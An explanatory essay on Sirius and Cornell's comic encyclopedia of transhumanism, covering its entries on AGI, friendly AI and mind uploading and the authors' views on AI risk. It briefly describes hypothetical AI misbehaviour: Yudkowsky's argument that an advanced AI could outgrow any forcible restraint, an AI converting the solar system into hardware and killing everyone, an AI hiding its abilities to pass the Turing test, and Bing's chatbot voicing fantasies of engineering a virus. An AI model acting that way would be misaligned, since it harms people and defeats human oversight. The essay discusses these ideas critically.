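# "Transcendence: The Disinformation Encyclopedia of Transhumanism and the Singularity" by R. U. Sirius and Jay Cornell

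## What is Transcendence, and why is it written as a comic encyclopedia?

*Transcendence: The Disinformation Encyclopedia of Transhumanism and the Singularity* is a humorous A-to-Z guide to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and low intelligence with technology. R. U. Sirius and Jay Cornell wrote it, and Disinformation Books, an imprint of the American publisher Red Wheel/Weiser, published it on 1 January 2015 as a 288-page paperback. The book opens with an introduction by each author. The publisher advertised "nearly ninety" entries, but the contents list on Barnes & Noble's *Transcendence* page has 92, from Abolitionism to Zero State.

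Sirius, whose real name is Ken Goffman, co-founded the early-1990s cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000* and, according to Singularity Weblog, later became editor-in-chief of the transhumanist magazine *h+*. Cornell, a web developer, had been managing editor of *h+* and sat on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

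The singularity of the subtitle is the predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Sirius takes his definition from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity*, an interview with Nick Gillespie for the magazine *Reason*, Sirius describes an artificial intelligence that becomes as smart as people, then smarter, and keeps raising its own intelligence until people are to it as worms are to people. Several other terms depend on that prospect. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or spots card fraud. Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. Friendly AI is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI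 whose designers give it goals that reliably benefit people. Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a person's mind into a computer, which some transhumanists hope would let them outlive their bodies.

### Where the format came from

The book was Sirius's idea, and it resembles one he edited in the early 1990s with the writer Rudy Rucker and the *Mondo* editor who went by Queen Mu. That book, *Mondo 2000: A User's Guide to the New Edge*, was an alphabetical introduction to cyberculture. In Gizmodo's *An Irreverent Guide To Transhumanism And The Singularity*, an interview with Sirius and Cornell, Sirius said the earlier guide had done well at carrying a strange subject into popular culture, and that the time seemed right to do the same "for (or to) transhumanism". The book does both. He told Lisa Webster, in *The Promise of Immortality in a Tech-Enhanced Heaven*, that the timing seemed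 right because people were just beginning to feel the effects of robotics, virtual reality and the printing of body parts, much as they were just beginning to feel those of digital technology when he made the first guide.

Sirius told Gizmodo that the A-to-Z arrangement "worked pretty well for Voltaire". Presumably he meant the *Philosophical Dictionary* of 1764, in which Voltaire used short alphabetical articles and a good deal of ridicule against the church. The comparison fits the form better than the purpose, because Sirius would like more people to look into the ideas he makes fun of, whereas Voltaire wanted people to drop the doctrines he ridiculed.

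Cornell's reasons for the format were practical. He thought a book in short pieces would be more accessible to readers who spent their days on tweets and listicles, and the format made it easier for two people to work together. In *R.U. Sirius and Jay Cornell, Transcendence*, a public discussion on the online community The WELL, Sirius and Cornell (2015) said that Sirius drew up a table of contents and they largely stuck to it, adding some topics and merging a few. They edited each other's writing without changing much. Cornell supposed a careful reader might be able to guess who had written what, though an entry can slip into "I" with no indication of which author is talking.

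Sirius picked the topics from his familiarity with "the obsessions of people in the transhumanist culture", so the book covers genomics and Moore's Law as well as sexbots, quadcopters and the Mormon Transhumanist Association. It lists people by first name, with the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey under A and the inventor Ray Kurzweil under R. The average entry is less than three pages long. Longevity gets seven pages, mind uploading six and friendly AI two. "Criticisms of Transhumanism" and "Psychedelic Transhumanism" get four each.

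Sirius and Cornell had less control over the cover. Cornell wrote in a comment under Slashdot's *R.U. Sirius Co-Authors New Book On Transhumanism* that their working title was "The User's Guide to Transhumanism", and that he still thought it "a little more on-point". It would also have echoed the *Mondo* guide. Sirius mentioned in Sirius, Cornell and Lebkowsky (2015), *R.U. Sirius and Jay Cornell, Transcendence*, a later part of the WELL discussion, that the publisher suggested "Transcendence". "Disinformation" is the name of the imprint. Cornell told Webster that the company meant the word tongue-in-cheek and that the book contained no disinformation. The working title also did not include "encyclopedia", a word that reviewers would hold against the book.

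The jokes were Sirius and Cornell's own choice. Sirius meant some of them for outsiders. He told Gizmodo that with transhumanism, as with any -ism, "the believers tend to chase people away from the belief", and that the people he knew who claimed to hate transhumanism mostly supported the technologies it promotes. If he was right, the movement's manner was putting people off, and making fun of it might get them to consider the ideas. He also wanted to amuse "and maybe upset" insiders. He told Gillespie that the cultures around transhumanism and the singularity needed to allow for a sense of humour and, in some cases, to develop one.

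Giulio Prisco (2015), in *Cosmism in "Transcendence"*, traced the book's tone to Timothy Leary, the psychologist and LSD advocate who took up space migration, intelligence increase and life extension in the 1970s and later wrote a book with Sirius. Prisco quoted a passage in which Leary's lesson for the movement is to aim at "a humane, playful, novelty-rich culture" instead of piling up IQ points and extra years. On that view, playfulness is part of the purpose of the enhancements. Prisco, a transhumanist himself, liked the book a good deal, but warned that some of his friends would need to "reload their sense of humor" before reading its comments about them.

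### One entry taken apart: "Abolitionism"

The two-page opening entry is about a plan to end all suffering, which originated with the English philosopher David Pearce. He founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. According to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he holds that abolishing suffering is technically feasible and ethically rational. He proposes "gradients" of bliss rather than uniform ecstasy. People would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, and could still act on the difference, but pain would no longer motivate them.

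The cross-reference under the title, to "Designer Babies", also hints at Pearce's method. Sirius and Cornell begin with "This may be crazy" before proposing an end to the suffering of every sentient being, and add that readers must have thought Europeans "weren't ambitious anymore". They then describe the plan without joking. The main tool would be germline engineering, meaning genetic changes that descendants inherit, aimed at the most happiness and the least pain. Other technologies would end scarcity and make human bodies less vulnerable.

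Under the subheading "Peace Among the Animals", Sirius and Cornell present Pearce's concern for animals as a bright idea that has just struck him ("Hey, let's make the animals peaceful and happy!"). They back this with a quotation from him about enlarging the mesolimbic dopamine system, part of the brain's reward system, and boosting its opioid and serotonin pathways, which they call "Quite a mouthful". They are making fun of Pearce's prose, not his plan. The joke also misfires a little, because the sentence they quote is about "a major transition in human evolution" and does not mention animals.

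From this point the text quotes other people, with the speaker's name before each passage. In one admiring sentence, the writer James Kent places Pearce "on the cusp of a modern philosophical movement" that looks beyond natural selection. Pearce then gives two grounds for "cautious optimism" in his own words.

Pearce's first ground is research suggesting that variants of a single gene, SCN9A, largely determine how sensitive a person is to pain. He expects that within "a decade or two" parents will be able to test embryos before implantation and choose the variants they want for their children, and that the nastier variants will become rarer as more parents do so. He does not recommend the very rare mutations that remove physical pain altogether, because a body has to detect damage somehow, and he thinks that doing so without felt pain would depend on advances in neuroprosthetics and artificial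 intelligence. His other ground concerns mood. He cites a 2007 paper in *Nature* as showing that one version of a gene can greatly improve or impair a whole life, and he predicts that our descendants will enjoy genetically programmed bliss every day.

Sirius and Cornell interrupt Pearce once. Where he mentions the research on SCN9A, they add a bracketed note referring readers to a magazine article, "or take Pearce's word for it". It is a good joke about how people read footnotes, but it is also their only comment on the evidence, and it doesn't help a reader judge whether one gene really does hold "the master key" to pain.

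The long passage probably comes from Pearce (2010), *Top Five Reasons Transhumanism Can Abolish Suffering*, which also covers pain and mood before turning to meat grown without animals and the suffering of wild animals. If so, Sirius and Cornell kept two of the five reasons and dropped the material that would have suited their subheading about animals. The book often borrows this way. Prisco noted that most chapters include excerpts from *h+* and from Acceler8or, a website that Sirius had also run, and Foreword Reviews' *Transcendence* describes chapters that end in sound bites from experts. Because Sirius and Cornell were drawing on their own back issues, most of the experts had already written for, or talked to, a transhumanist publication.

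Of the roughly 540 words in "Abolitionism", about 370 are Pearce's and 40 are Kent's. Sirius and Cornell wrote the rest, less than a quarter of the entry, and nearly all the comedy is in their part. Nobody in the entry argues against the plan. Pearce asks how anyone could guard against side effects and what a population born happy would mean for society, but his next prediction follows immediately, with no answer to either question.

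Joelle Renstrom (2018) raised an obvious objection in *It's the end of the world as we know it and we feel fantastic*, arguing that the project would cost trillions and that only the wealthy would get the treatments. Her paper came too late for the book, but Sirius and Cornell already knew of the worry. Cornell raised it unprompted with Gizmodo, saying that nobody wants an immortal overclass of rich people "whose enhanced children get all the best jobs", though he added that rich early buyers help to make things cheaper for everyone else. The "Abolitionism" entry doesn't mention this worry. The book covers criticism in a separate entry, so someone who looks up only Pearce's plan will find teasing but no objections. Despite its sceptical tone, the "Abolitionism" entry is close to pure advocacy.

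The entry on de Grey is built in much the same way: jokes about his "Father Time beard" and his taste for gloomy British post-punk, then an explanation of his approach to ageing by the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov, then an interview with de Grey by Sirius. "Artificial Life", on computer simulations of living things, has no guest speakers, so the authors do the advocacy themselves. They conclude that great complexity can arise from simple rules, and tell readers to remember this the next time "someone scoffs at the empowering possibilities of transhumanist tech".

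### Jester and diplomat

Cornell's introduction has the same blend in one voice. In the extract that *Utne Reader* printed as Cornell (2015), *Techno-Optimism*, he points out that people once hailed the telegraph, dynamite and the aeroplane as inventions that would end war, and calls this wishful thinking. He then presents transhumanism as "today's edgiest form of techno-optimism". He concedes that official worries about it "aren't all easily dismissible", but insists that "naysayers, pearl-clutchers, and tear-squeezers" must not be the ones to stop progress with red tape. He argues against the regulators but treats catastrophe as a joke. Near the end he welcomes readers to the age of "Tom Swift and His Homemade Biomedical Implant", after the boy inventor of American children's novels, and hopes that it will not turn out to be the age of Tom Swift and his world-devouring nanobots.

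Sirius told Gizmodo that the movement's factions include libertarians, left-leaning anarchists, longevity researchers and "grinders", who put homemade devices into their own bodies. He felt that he was somewhere in the middle of them all and tried to be "both court jester and diplomat at the same time". These roles conflict, and the entry "Abolitionism" is a compromise between them. It makes a few jokes at Pearce's expense, then gives him most of the space.

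Cornell saw it as a strength of the book that he and Sirius were neither "fanatical believers" nor "cynical naysayers". He said they looked at the subject sympathetically and expressed skepticism where they thought it was warranted, which describes the entries well. In a comment on Slashdot, he went further and said they had "tried hard to be objective", although both were "largely supportive of transhumanism". That objectivity is harder to see in an entry that quotes two enthusiasts and no opponent, whatever private doubts he and Sirius had.

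Sirius kept some distance from transhumanists. He pointed out on The WELL that the book refers to them as "they", never "I". He told Gizmodo that he was agnostic about the singularity, and suspected that people who were sure it would or wouldn't happen had "similar character structures but different temperaments".

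## What does the book say about smarter-than-human AI, friendly AI and mind uploading?

Sirius and Cornell give artificial intelligence a fair amount of space. The contents list on Barnes & Noble has nine entries on AI, the singularity or copying minds, which together fill about 28 pages, roughly a ninth of the A-to-Z. None is titled "Superintelligence" or "Existential Risk". Neither Eliezer Yudkowsky nor Nick Bostrom has an entry, although two of the nine, "Friendly AI" and "Fun Theory", are about Yudkowsky's ideas, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out a few months before theirs.

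The starting pages in the list roughly show how much space each subject got. The nine entries are below, with three others for comparison.

| Entry | Starts on page | Approximate length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mind Uploading | 130 | 6 |
| The Singularity | 214 | 6 |
| Artificial General Intelligence | 14 | 3 |
| Law of Accelerating Returns | 104 | 3 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 197 | 3 |
| Artificial Intelligence | 19 | 2 |
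| Friendly AI | 78 | 2 |
| Rapture of the Nerds | 195 | 2 |
| Fun Theory | 81 | 1 |
| *Warbots* | 256 | 5 |
| *Quadcopters* | 187 | 3 |
| *Sexbots* | 209 | 2 |

By page count, the entry on friendly AI is as long as the one on sexbots and shorter than the one on quadcopters. But page counts are a crude measure, since "Abolitionism" and "Artificial Intelligence" both take up two pages and the second has only about half as many words. The titles also don't reliably show what the entries cover. Sirius and Cornell may well discuss superintelligence under "The Singularity", and human extinction under "Friendly AI" or "Criticisms of Transhumanism".

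Cornell told readers of Slashdot that he and Sirius couldn't cover everything, "certainly not in any depth", in the number of words they had. The limit is a fair excuse for short entries, but it also makes the division of space better evidence of their priorities, because each page on quadcopters left less room for other topics. They probably saw the problem of making advanced AI safe as one small topic among 92, though the space they gave it doesn't show what they thought of the problem.

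### Narrow AI and general AI

Sirius and Cornell wrote the entry on artificial general intelligence with Surfdaddy Orca, a pseudonymous *h+* contributor. The first AI researchers wanted to build "thinking machines" with the general intelligence of a person. This proved so difficult that for decades most of their successors worked instead on narrow AI, programs that each do one limited task. Examples include search engines, military scheduling programs, the chess program Deep Blue and the software the NSA uses to look for patterns in phone calls. According to the entry, a growing number of researchers have recently wanted to return to the original goal.

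The three writers date the term AGI to 2003 and explain that it was meant to be broader than "human-level" or "human-like" AI. A machine could have general intelligence and still think quite differently from a person. But the only route to AGI they describe is reverse engineering the brain, and they refer readers to Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* for that.

The separate entry on artificial intelligence covers narrow AI. AGI "doesn't really exist yet", but narrow AI answers telephones "(badly!)", drives cars, targets drone strikes, and corrects the author's typing when he doesn't want it to. The entry doesn't comment on the drone strikes. Sirius and Cornell think the main weakness of these systems is that they can barely respond to anything unexpected.

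The entry ends with a passage by the science writer Steven Kotler about robots built by Jeff Krichmar, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine. Krichmar gave the robots a system for judging what is good or bad for them, instead of programming each behaviour in advance. The system is modelled on the brain's use of dopamine for wanting and reward, and noradrenaline for vigilance and surprise. When a robot bumps into a sensor in a maze, a signal prompts it to react and to remember the circumstances. Kotler claims that the robots "develop personalities" and that their learning mimics what happens in real brains. Sirius and Cornell write more cautiously that such systems "appear outwardly to mimic" human abilities, but they do not address Kotler's stronger claim.

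### A survey without dates

More than half of the AGI entry comes from *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), an *h+* article about a survey of specialists. The book calls the survey "a 2010 AGI survey by h+", but the three researchers conducted it in March 2009, at an AGI conference in Washington. The magazine published the highlights in February 2010.

They surveyed 21 people. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others worked for AI research organisations or technology companies, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research. The researchers asked when AI would reach each of four milestones:

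- passing the Turing test, by holding a conversation in which people take the machine for a person
- matching a third-grade pupil, a child of about eight, at schoolwork
- producing science worthy of a Nobel Prize
- becoming more intelligent than any human

According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A 2010 Slashdot post by destinyland, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, counted seven people who expected AI to produce Nobel-quality science within 20 years. Opinion split most sharply over superhuman AI. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blog post about the article, Elhefnawy (2010) read the article's chart as showing that eleven people expected superhuman AI by the 2040s and nine answered "never".

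The excerpt in the book, subheaded "When Will We Get Human-Level AIs?", contains no forecast years because the magazine had put them in a chart and the entry includes only the surrounding prose. According to the excerpt, most of the experts were optimistic about AGI "coming fairly quickly", and all of them gave at least a 10% chance of some milestones "within a few decades". These results are hard to interpret without the sample size or the spread of the answers.

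The omission matters because Sirius drew a stronger conclusion from the book. In his WELL discussion with Cornell, he said that, according to the book, "virtually all" the people working on AGI believe that greater-than-human intelligences will come, in anywhere from ten years to hundreds of years. He may have had another entry in mind, but if Elhefnawy read the chart correctly, nearly half the specialists in the book's survey did not expect such intelligences to come.

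The sample may also not have been typical. AI Impacts points out that people who attend a conference on AGI are probably unusually optimistic about when it will arrive. The book leaves out a 2006 poll, cited by Goertzel and colleagues, of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. In that poll, 41% said computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their own results agreed with this "in broad terms", which overstates the agreement.

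In the excerpt Sirius and Cornell kept, experts disagree about which AI milestone would come first. One thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because an AI would have to hide the ways in which it was cleverer than a person to pass the test. Another agreed that the test demanded something extra, since the machine would have to "fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies". A third expected advances in language processing to let AI pass a third-grade exam first, without making it as intelligent as an eight-year-old. The excerpt ends with the thought that nobody has a compelling reason to spend money on making a computer act less intelligent than it is.

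### The question about harm

The same article also covers what AGI might do to the world. Goertzel and colleagues asked the experts how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military or a private company seeking profit. The answers "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 experts put the probability above 60% in all three cases. Some worried mainly about the AI itself, and others about the people who would control it. One predicted that within thirty years computers would do nearly all trained intellectual work "for pennies an hour" and eliminate almost all decently paid jobs. Another imagined great wealth and "a long and pleasant retirement for everyone".

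None of this is in the book's AGI entry. Four people out of 21 is weak evidence about the future, and Sirius and Cornell may have used the figure elsewhere in the book. Still, it was probably the most newsworthy result in the article, since it came from people who were trying to build AGI or hoped that someone would. The one-paragraph Slashdot post by destinyland includes it. The AGI entry doesn't direct readers to the subject either, since it cross-references "Artificial Intelligence" and "The Singularity" but not "Friendly AI".

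### How the Turing test forecast turned out

The optimists did better than Elhefnawy expected, though it was sensible in 2010 to guess that the specialists would tend to be overoptimistic. In 2025, fifteen years before the survey's median date, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. This test was easier than the one the survey intended, because the researchers steered respondents who asked which version to consider towards an hour-long conversation.

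The experts who talked about faking human quirks were right about the difficulty. GPT-4.5 did so well only when Jones and Bergen told it to adopt a humanlike persona. When they didn't, people took it for the human well under half the time.

The milestone of superhuman AI is harder to date, because AI is now better than people at some kinds of intellectual work and worse at others.

### What two pages on friendly AI could hold

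Barnes & Noble's free sample ends in the entry on Aubrey de Grey and doesn't include the two pages on friendly AI, so only the printed book shows how Sirius and Cornell cover the subject. The argument they had to explain is easier to find.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "friendly AI" for AI that is advanced enough to make plans in the real world and acts in ways that benefit people without harming them. Such an AI might improve its own design, add hardware and run on transistors far faster than neurons, so it could pass the human level quickly and by a wide margin. Yudkowsky therefore rejected any safeguard that works only while the AI is weak or believes something false, because it would eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so its safety would have to come from its own goals. Its designers couldn't just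 give it a list of correct actions, because the right action depends on the facts. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Ideally, the AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

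Yudkowsky also considered a sceptic's story in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He replied that the story works only because everybody who hears it already knows that this would be unfriendly. He argued that people use complicated mental equipment to make such judgements, and that an AI that fully understood this equipment might not need crude prohibitions. But an AI could understand exactly why people would object and still do it. Much of the rest of the nearly 300-page paper is about how to design an AI's goals.

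The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that published the paper, later described friendly AI more briefly as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". The definition and the reason for distrusting restraints would fit into 300 words, with room for the Riemann story and a joke. The methods for building such an AI would not fit, so readers could learn from the two pages why people worried but couldn't judge whether Yudkowsky had a solution.

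Researchers began replacing the term "friendly AI" with "AI alignment" around 2015, the year the book came out, according to GreaterWrong's *friendly artificial intelligence*, a reference page from the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, a magazine article about a recent debate, reports that Yudkowsky considers friendly AI a failure because AI has become a "black box" that he thinks is almost impossible to align.

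"Fun Theory", at one page, is about what people would do if everything went well. On his website, Yudkowsky lists the questions fun theory is supposed to answer, including how much fun the universe contains, whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun. The second question is a serious one for anyone who proposes to live for thousands of years.

### Kurzweil and the singularity

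Ray Kurzweil gets much more space than Yudkowsky. The book has three pages under his name, four on Singularity University, which he co-founded, and three on the "law of accelerating returns", his claim that technological progress builds on itself and so keeps speeding up. The entry on "The Singularity" brings the total on subjects closely associated with him to 16 pages. The AGI entry also credits him with the label "narrow AI". This coverage shows how prominent he was in the movement, but not whether Sirius and Cornell believed his predictions.

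The title "Rapture of the Nerds" is also a common jibe that likens the singularity to the moment when, in some Christian beliefs, the faithful rise to heaven. Sirius told Gizmodo he thought the phrase was funny. Cornell called it "a great quip" with more than a little truth in it, because people enthusiastic about a secular ideology often behave like religious zealots.

Sirius made a similar comparison in the book, in a passage he quoted in his email interview with Webster without naming the entry. He writes there that the transhuman future seems to offer "many of the same promises as most religions", including immortality in a sort of heavenly place, real or digital. He added that people who are certain that machines will far exceed human intelligence, or that minds will move into computers, "are involved in faith", while people who have looked at the science and think these things likely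 are merely optimists. By that test, the experts in the AGI survey were optimists, since they gave probabilities.

### Cornell's case against uploading

No idea in the book is more extreme than mind uploading. On The WELL, Sirius grouped it with the "really extreme out there stuff" that attracts the most attention, and he later pointed out that the movement's own Transhumanist Declaration mentions neither disembodied minds nor smarter-than-human AI. The six pages on uploading probably reflect public fascination more than its place in the movement's official programme.

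Cornell described the book's section on uploading as "particularly skeptical". He and Sirius were replying to a member of The WELL who had complained that transhumanists ignore the body, and that gut bacteria alone should make them doubt that "you" could survive without it. Cornell was defending his own work, but he made the same case against uploading in several interviews.

One of Cornell's objections to uploading is practical. He told Webster that the human mind is so subtle, and so rooted in "our meat bodies", that uploading will be far harder than many people think and may be impossible. In an earlier discussion of AGI on The WELL, he had explained that genes, hormones, diet and other people all affect a brain, and that a change in light or smell can alter a mood. This raises the question of whether software should imitate all of that or ignore it. The question is harder for uploading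 than for AGI, because the builders of an AGI can leave out whatever they don't need, as Cornell suggested, but an upload that leaves out too much is no longer the same person.

He also doubted that an uploaded mind would stay sane. He asked Gizmodo to imagine it cut off from normal bodily senses and thinking millions of times faster than before. On The WELL he put the speed at ten million times and wondered whether every hour would feel like ten million hours, which is more than 1,100 years. He said an ordinary person would seem to take a year to speak three or four words, though at a normal rate of speech it would be about five months.

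This objection has fairly good answers. An upload need not run at full speed, and its operators could slow it down whenever it wanted to talk. It could also have senses. The book's publicity describes minds in "solid-state bodies or virtual environments", either of which could supply sights and sounds. No one knows whether a simulated body would be good enough to keep a person sane.

Cornell's last objection is that even a perfect upload that talks exactly like you might be only a copy, and engineering can't remove that doubt. He told Gizmodo that an outside observer might notice no difference, but that this would be little comfort to "your inside observer" when "old-fashioned Meat You" dies. The worry is clearest if the original survives the procedure, because there would then be two people with the same memories, and the one made of flesh would still face death. A Slashdot reader who expected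 uploading to work made the same point, writing that he would still die, "probably bitterly jealous of my immortal self".

Some philosophers would say that Cornell is looking for the wrong thing. They think a person continues wherever the same memories and character continue, whether in neurons or silicon. This is easier to accept when there is only one successor than when the original still exists. Cornell did not try to settle whether an upload would be the same person. Faster computers won't settle it either, but it is the question that matters most for anyone who wants to avoid dying by uploading.

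## Did the authors themselves think AI was dangerous?

AI was not among the dangers that most worried either Sirius or Cornell in 2015, though for very different reasons. The book came out just as newspapers were starting to cover the subject. In 2014 the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd reported in *Silicon Valley Sharknado* that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was investing in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them rather than to make money. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. A Gizmodo interviewer asked Sirius and Cornell what they made of the sudden interest.

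Cornell wondered whether word had gone out on "some secret email list". As far as he knew, AGI had progressed for many years without any huge recent leap, and like controlled fusion it "always seems to be 20 years in the future". Perhaps, he said, using Siri on their iPhones had got people thinking. A likelier cause was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended on Twitter in August 2014. Cornell was also a little behind on the research. In 2013 the London company DeepMind had shown a program that learned to play several Atari games from the screen image, and Google bought the company a few weeks later. The program wasn't general, so his remark was defensible, but learning several different games was a step towards generality.

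Cornell's answer to Gizmodo was only about timing. He saw no reason for alarm in 2014, but he didn't say that superintelligence would be safe. A machine that is 20 years away may still be dangerous when it arrives, and a long delay helps mainly if people use it to prepare.

Sirius guessed that the alarm about AI might have something to do with Google's hiring of Kurzweil. He thought the people raising it were mainly "pretty well off", and that most others had more immediate threats, or at least burdens, to worry about. This is a fair point about priorities, since someone facing eviction has little time to think about superintelligence, but it is a weak argument about the risk. An AI that killed everyone would kill the poor too, and whether a warning is true doesn't depend on the wealth of the person giving it.

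Sirius was also "a bit skeptical" that AGI would exceed human intelligence this century "in a way that we can talk about meaningfully". He doubted the comparison as well as the date, because he expected machine intelligence to be so unlike ours that people would need a different way of discussing it. A machine could still endanger people even if its intelligence couldn't be compared with theirs.

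### Pathogens, weather and money

Cornell, an adviser to the Lifeboat Foundation, took catastrophic risks seriously, and his main fear was biological. He told Gizmodo that as genetic engineering becomes cheaper and easier, it becomes more likely that "some terrorist or apocalyptic nut" will try to make a super-Ebola in the kitchen. In 2015 this was easier to picture than a hostile superintelligence, because it required only falling prices and one person with terrible intentions, not a scientific leap. The two fears have since become harder to separate, because the leading AI companies now test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

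Sirius was agnostic about the singularity and worried more about politics than about AI. He told Slashdot that he had "never been able to work up a fear of the robot apocalypse" and was much more concerned about government or big capital dominating technology. He told Gizmodo that he was more sceptical about human politics than about AGI, and that nasty weather, conflict and "bad memes" would probably take over during that decade and the next "and never let go". A year earlier, he wrote in *Some Comments About The Transhumanist Project (2014)* that the tools for a freer and more generous civilisation were gathering, but that culture and the environment were leaning towards "epic failure".

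He had also seen how some transhumanists thought about money. Mondo 2000's *Steal This Singularity Part 3* describes a talk he attended in the back room of a Pizza Hut in 2008, soon after he became editor of *h+*. The speaker predicted that nanotechnology would keep people healthy indefinitely and that each of them could own a chunk of the galaxy. But his main aim was to sell places with Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. He assumed that savings would still matter in a future without death, and he spent most of the talk arguing that the law shouldn't count frozen customers as dead, so that they could keep earning interest.

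### "Steal This Singularity"

That essay belongs to a series that Sirius began in 2012 and that shares its title with an entry in the book. The title plays on *Steal This Book*, a 1971 manual by Abbie Hoffman of the radical Yippies for living on free goods taken from corporations. In *Tripulations 1968*, a page of posts on the *Mondo 2000* website, Sirius first defines "Steal This Singularity" as the notion that big capital and authoritarian states should not dominate our technological society, now or in future. His second definition is that people in a robotised future shouldn't behave like robots, and should still be able to "dance like James Brown" and "revolt like Joan of Arc". In an addendum he says that the phrase has "almost nothing to do with" machines becoming smarter than people, and that he just likes the name. The entry in the book presumably presents the same idea.

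Sirius gives a historical reason for bringing up Hoffman. The Yippies started the first magazine devoted mainly to phone phreaking, the art of tricking the telephone network into giving free calls. John Draper, the best-known phreak, spent time at their New York headquarters, and Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak sold phreaking devices called blue boxes before they founded Apple. Sirius concludes that the Yippies started the digital revolution, though he calls this history "solid-if-hallucinatory". The precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to steal a technology from big capital, since the blue boxes led to one of the largest corporations in the world.

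The first essay in the series came out of an afternoon at the 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference founded by Yudkowsky's institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. In the long version published by IEET, a transhumanist think tank, Sirius describes going home and watching *I'm Still Here*, a film in which the actor Joaquin Phoenix pretends to quit acting to become a terrible rapper. Sirius was struck by how much uncertainty could come from very stupid behaviour with no rational purpose. At bedtime he realised he couldn't remember anything he had heard at the summit.

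Until then he had meant the slogan politically. Now he also complained that engineers, with their clever, logical "monkey-mind", should not be allowed to impose their limited idea of humanity on everyone else. He thought tricksters, surrealists and hedonists would have to hijack the engineers' singularity and leave room in it for things nobody can code. He noticed no role for artists at the summit and hardly any mention of sex. He also recalled suggesting to Kurzweil in an interview that utopia might involve people being happy, and that Kurzweil immediately pictured everyone on something like morphine. The Kurzweil Library's *Steal This Singularity* (2012), an excerpt on Kurzweil's own website, includes that story.

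### Does it answer the argument about AI risk?

Sirius says he was talking about something else. Worrying about who owns an AI assumes that the owner can control it, and Yudkowsky argues that perhaps nobody can. The AI in the Riemann story would be just as deadly whoever owned it, so breaking up the big technology companies would not save anyone in that story, though it might be an excellent idea for other reasons.

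But Sirius's view has more merit than his addendum suggests. He writes that a good future "requires some intentionality", in programming as well as in activism, because the technology won't ensure it. Yudkowsky started from the same premise. Sirius's complaint about engineers also resembles Yudkowsky's worry that an AI's programmers might have the wrong values. Ownership affects safety too, because a company racing its rivals for profit has a reason to release a system before anyone understands it. Some of the specialists in the AGI survey were more worried about the people in control than about the AI.

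The essay eventually discusses superintelligence. If technology stops at tools that enhance people, Sirius expects a diversity of "mindstyles", with some people refining their rationality and others living in a permanent arts festival. He then supposes that engineers create a vastly superior intelligence, which might replace people or dominate their brains from within. He asks what would become of the qualities that produced Rimbaud, Dalí and Bob Dylan, and whether anyone would still be driven into ecstasy dancing to James Brown. He does not ask whether people would survive.

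His slogan therefore deals with only part of the problem. It is a reasonable answer to what advanced AI should be for and who should decide, but it doesn't address the technical question of whether anyone could make a superintelligence stick to that decision.

### Sirius on the chatbots

Sirius mostly kept his view after ChatGPT was released. He was by then a columnist for *Mindplex*, the magazine of Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who had co-written the survey quoted in the book. In his April 2023 column *AIMania*, Sirius wrote that Musk, Wozniak and the other signatories of a recent open letter calling for a pause in AI development were indulging in "panicky handwaving". He suspected they were reacting to a much-publicised interview with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in which it called itself Sydney and listed fantasies about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes. Sirius thought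 the chatbot sounded like a perfect parody of a contemporary person.

Sirius was harder on Yudkowsky, who had argued in *Time* that governments should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. He compared this with the American officer in Vietnam who reportedly said it had become necessary to destroy a village to save it, and suggested keeping Yudkowsky away from fissionable materials. The comparison leaves out Yudkowsky's premise that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Someone who believes that will accept large risks to prevent it. Sirius's column doesn't challenge that premise, so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong.

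The column does see risks in AI. Sirius credits it with help in drug development and climate mapping, then writes that the chatbots "aren't that good" but might be "good enough to push societies on the brink into collapse", because they offer cheap new ways to commit fraud. He says the profit motive is probably the main reason for caution, adding that "'Don't be evil' doesn't scale", a dig at Google's old motto. His other fear is comic but also quite serious. After shouting at a telephone chatbot for a human being, he imagines an advanced AI future in which every human need has to fit a multiple-choice menu. This repeats the 2012 complaint about engineers, now from the point of view of an angry customer.

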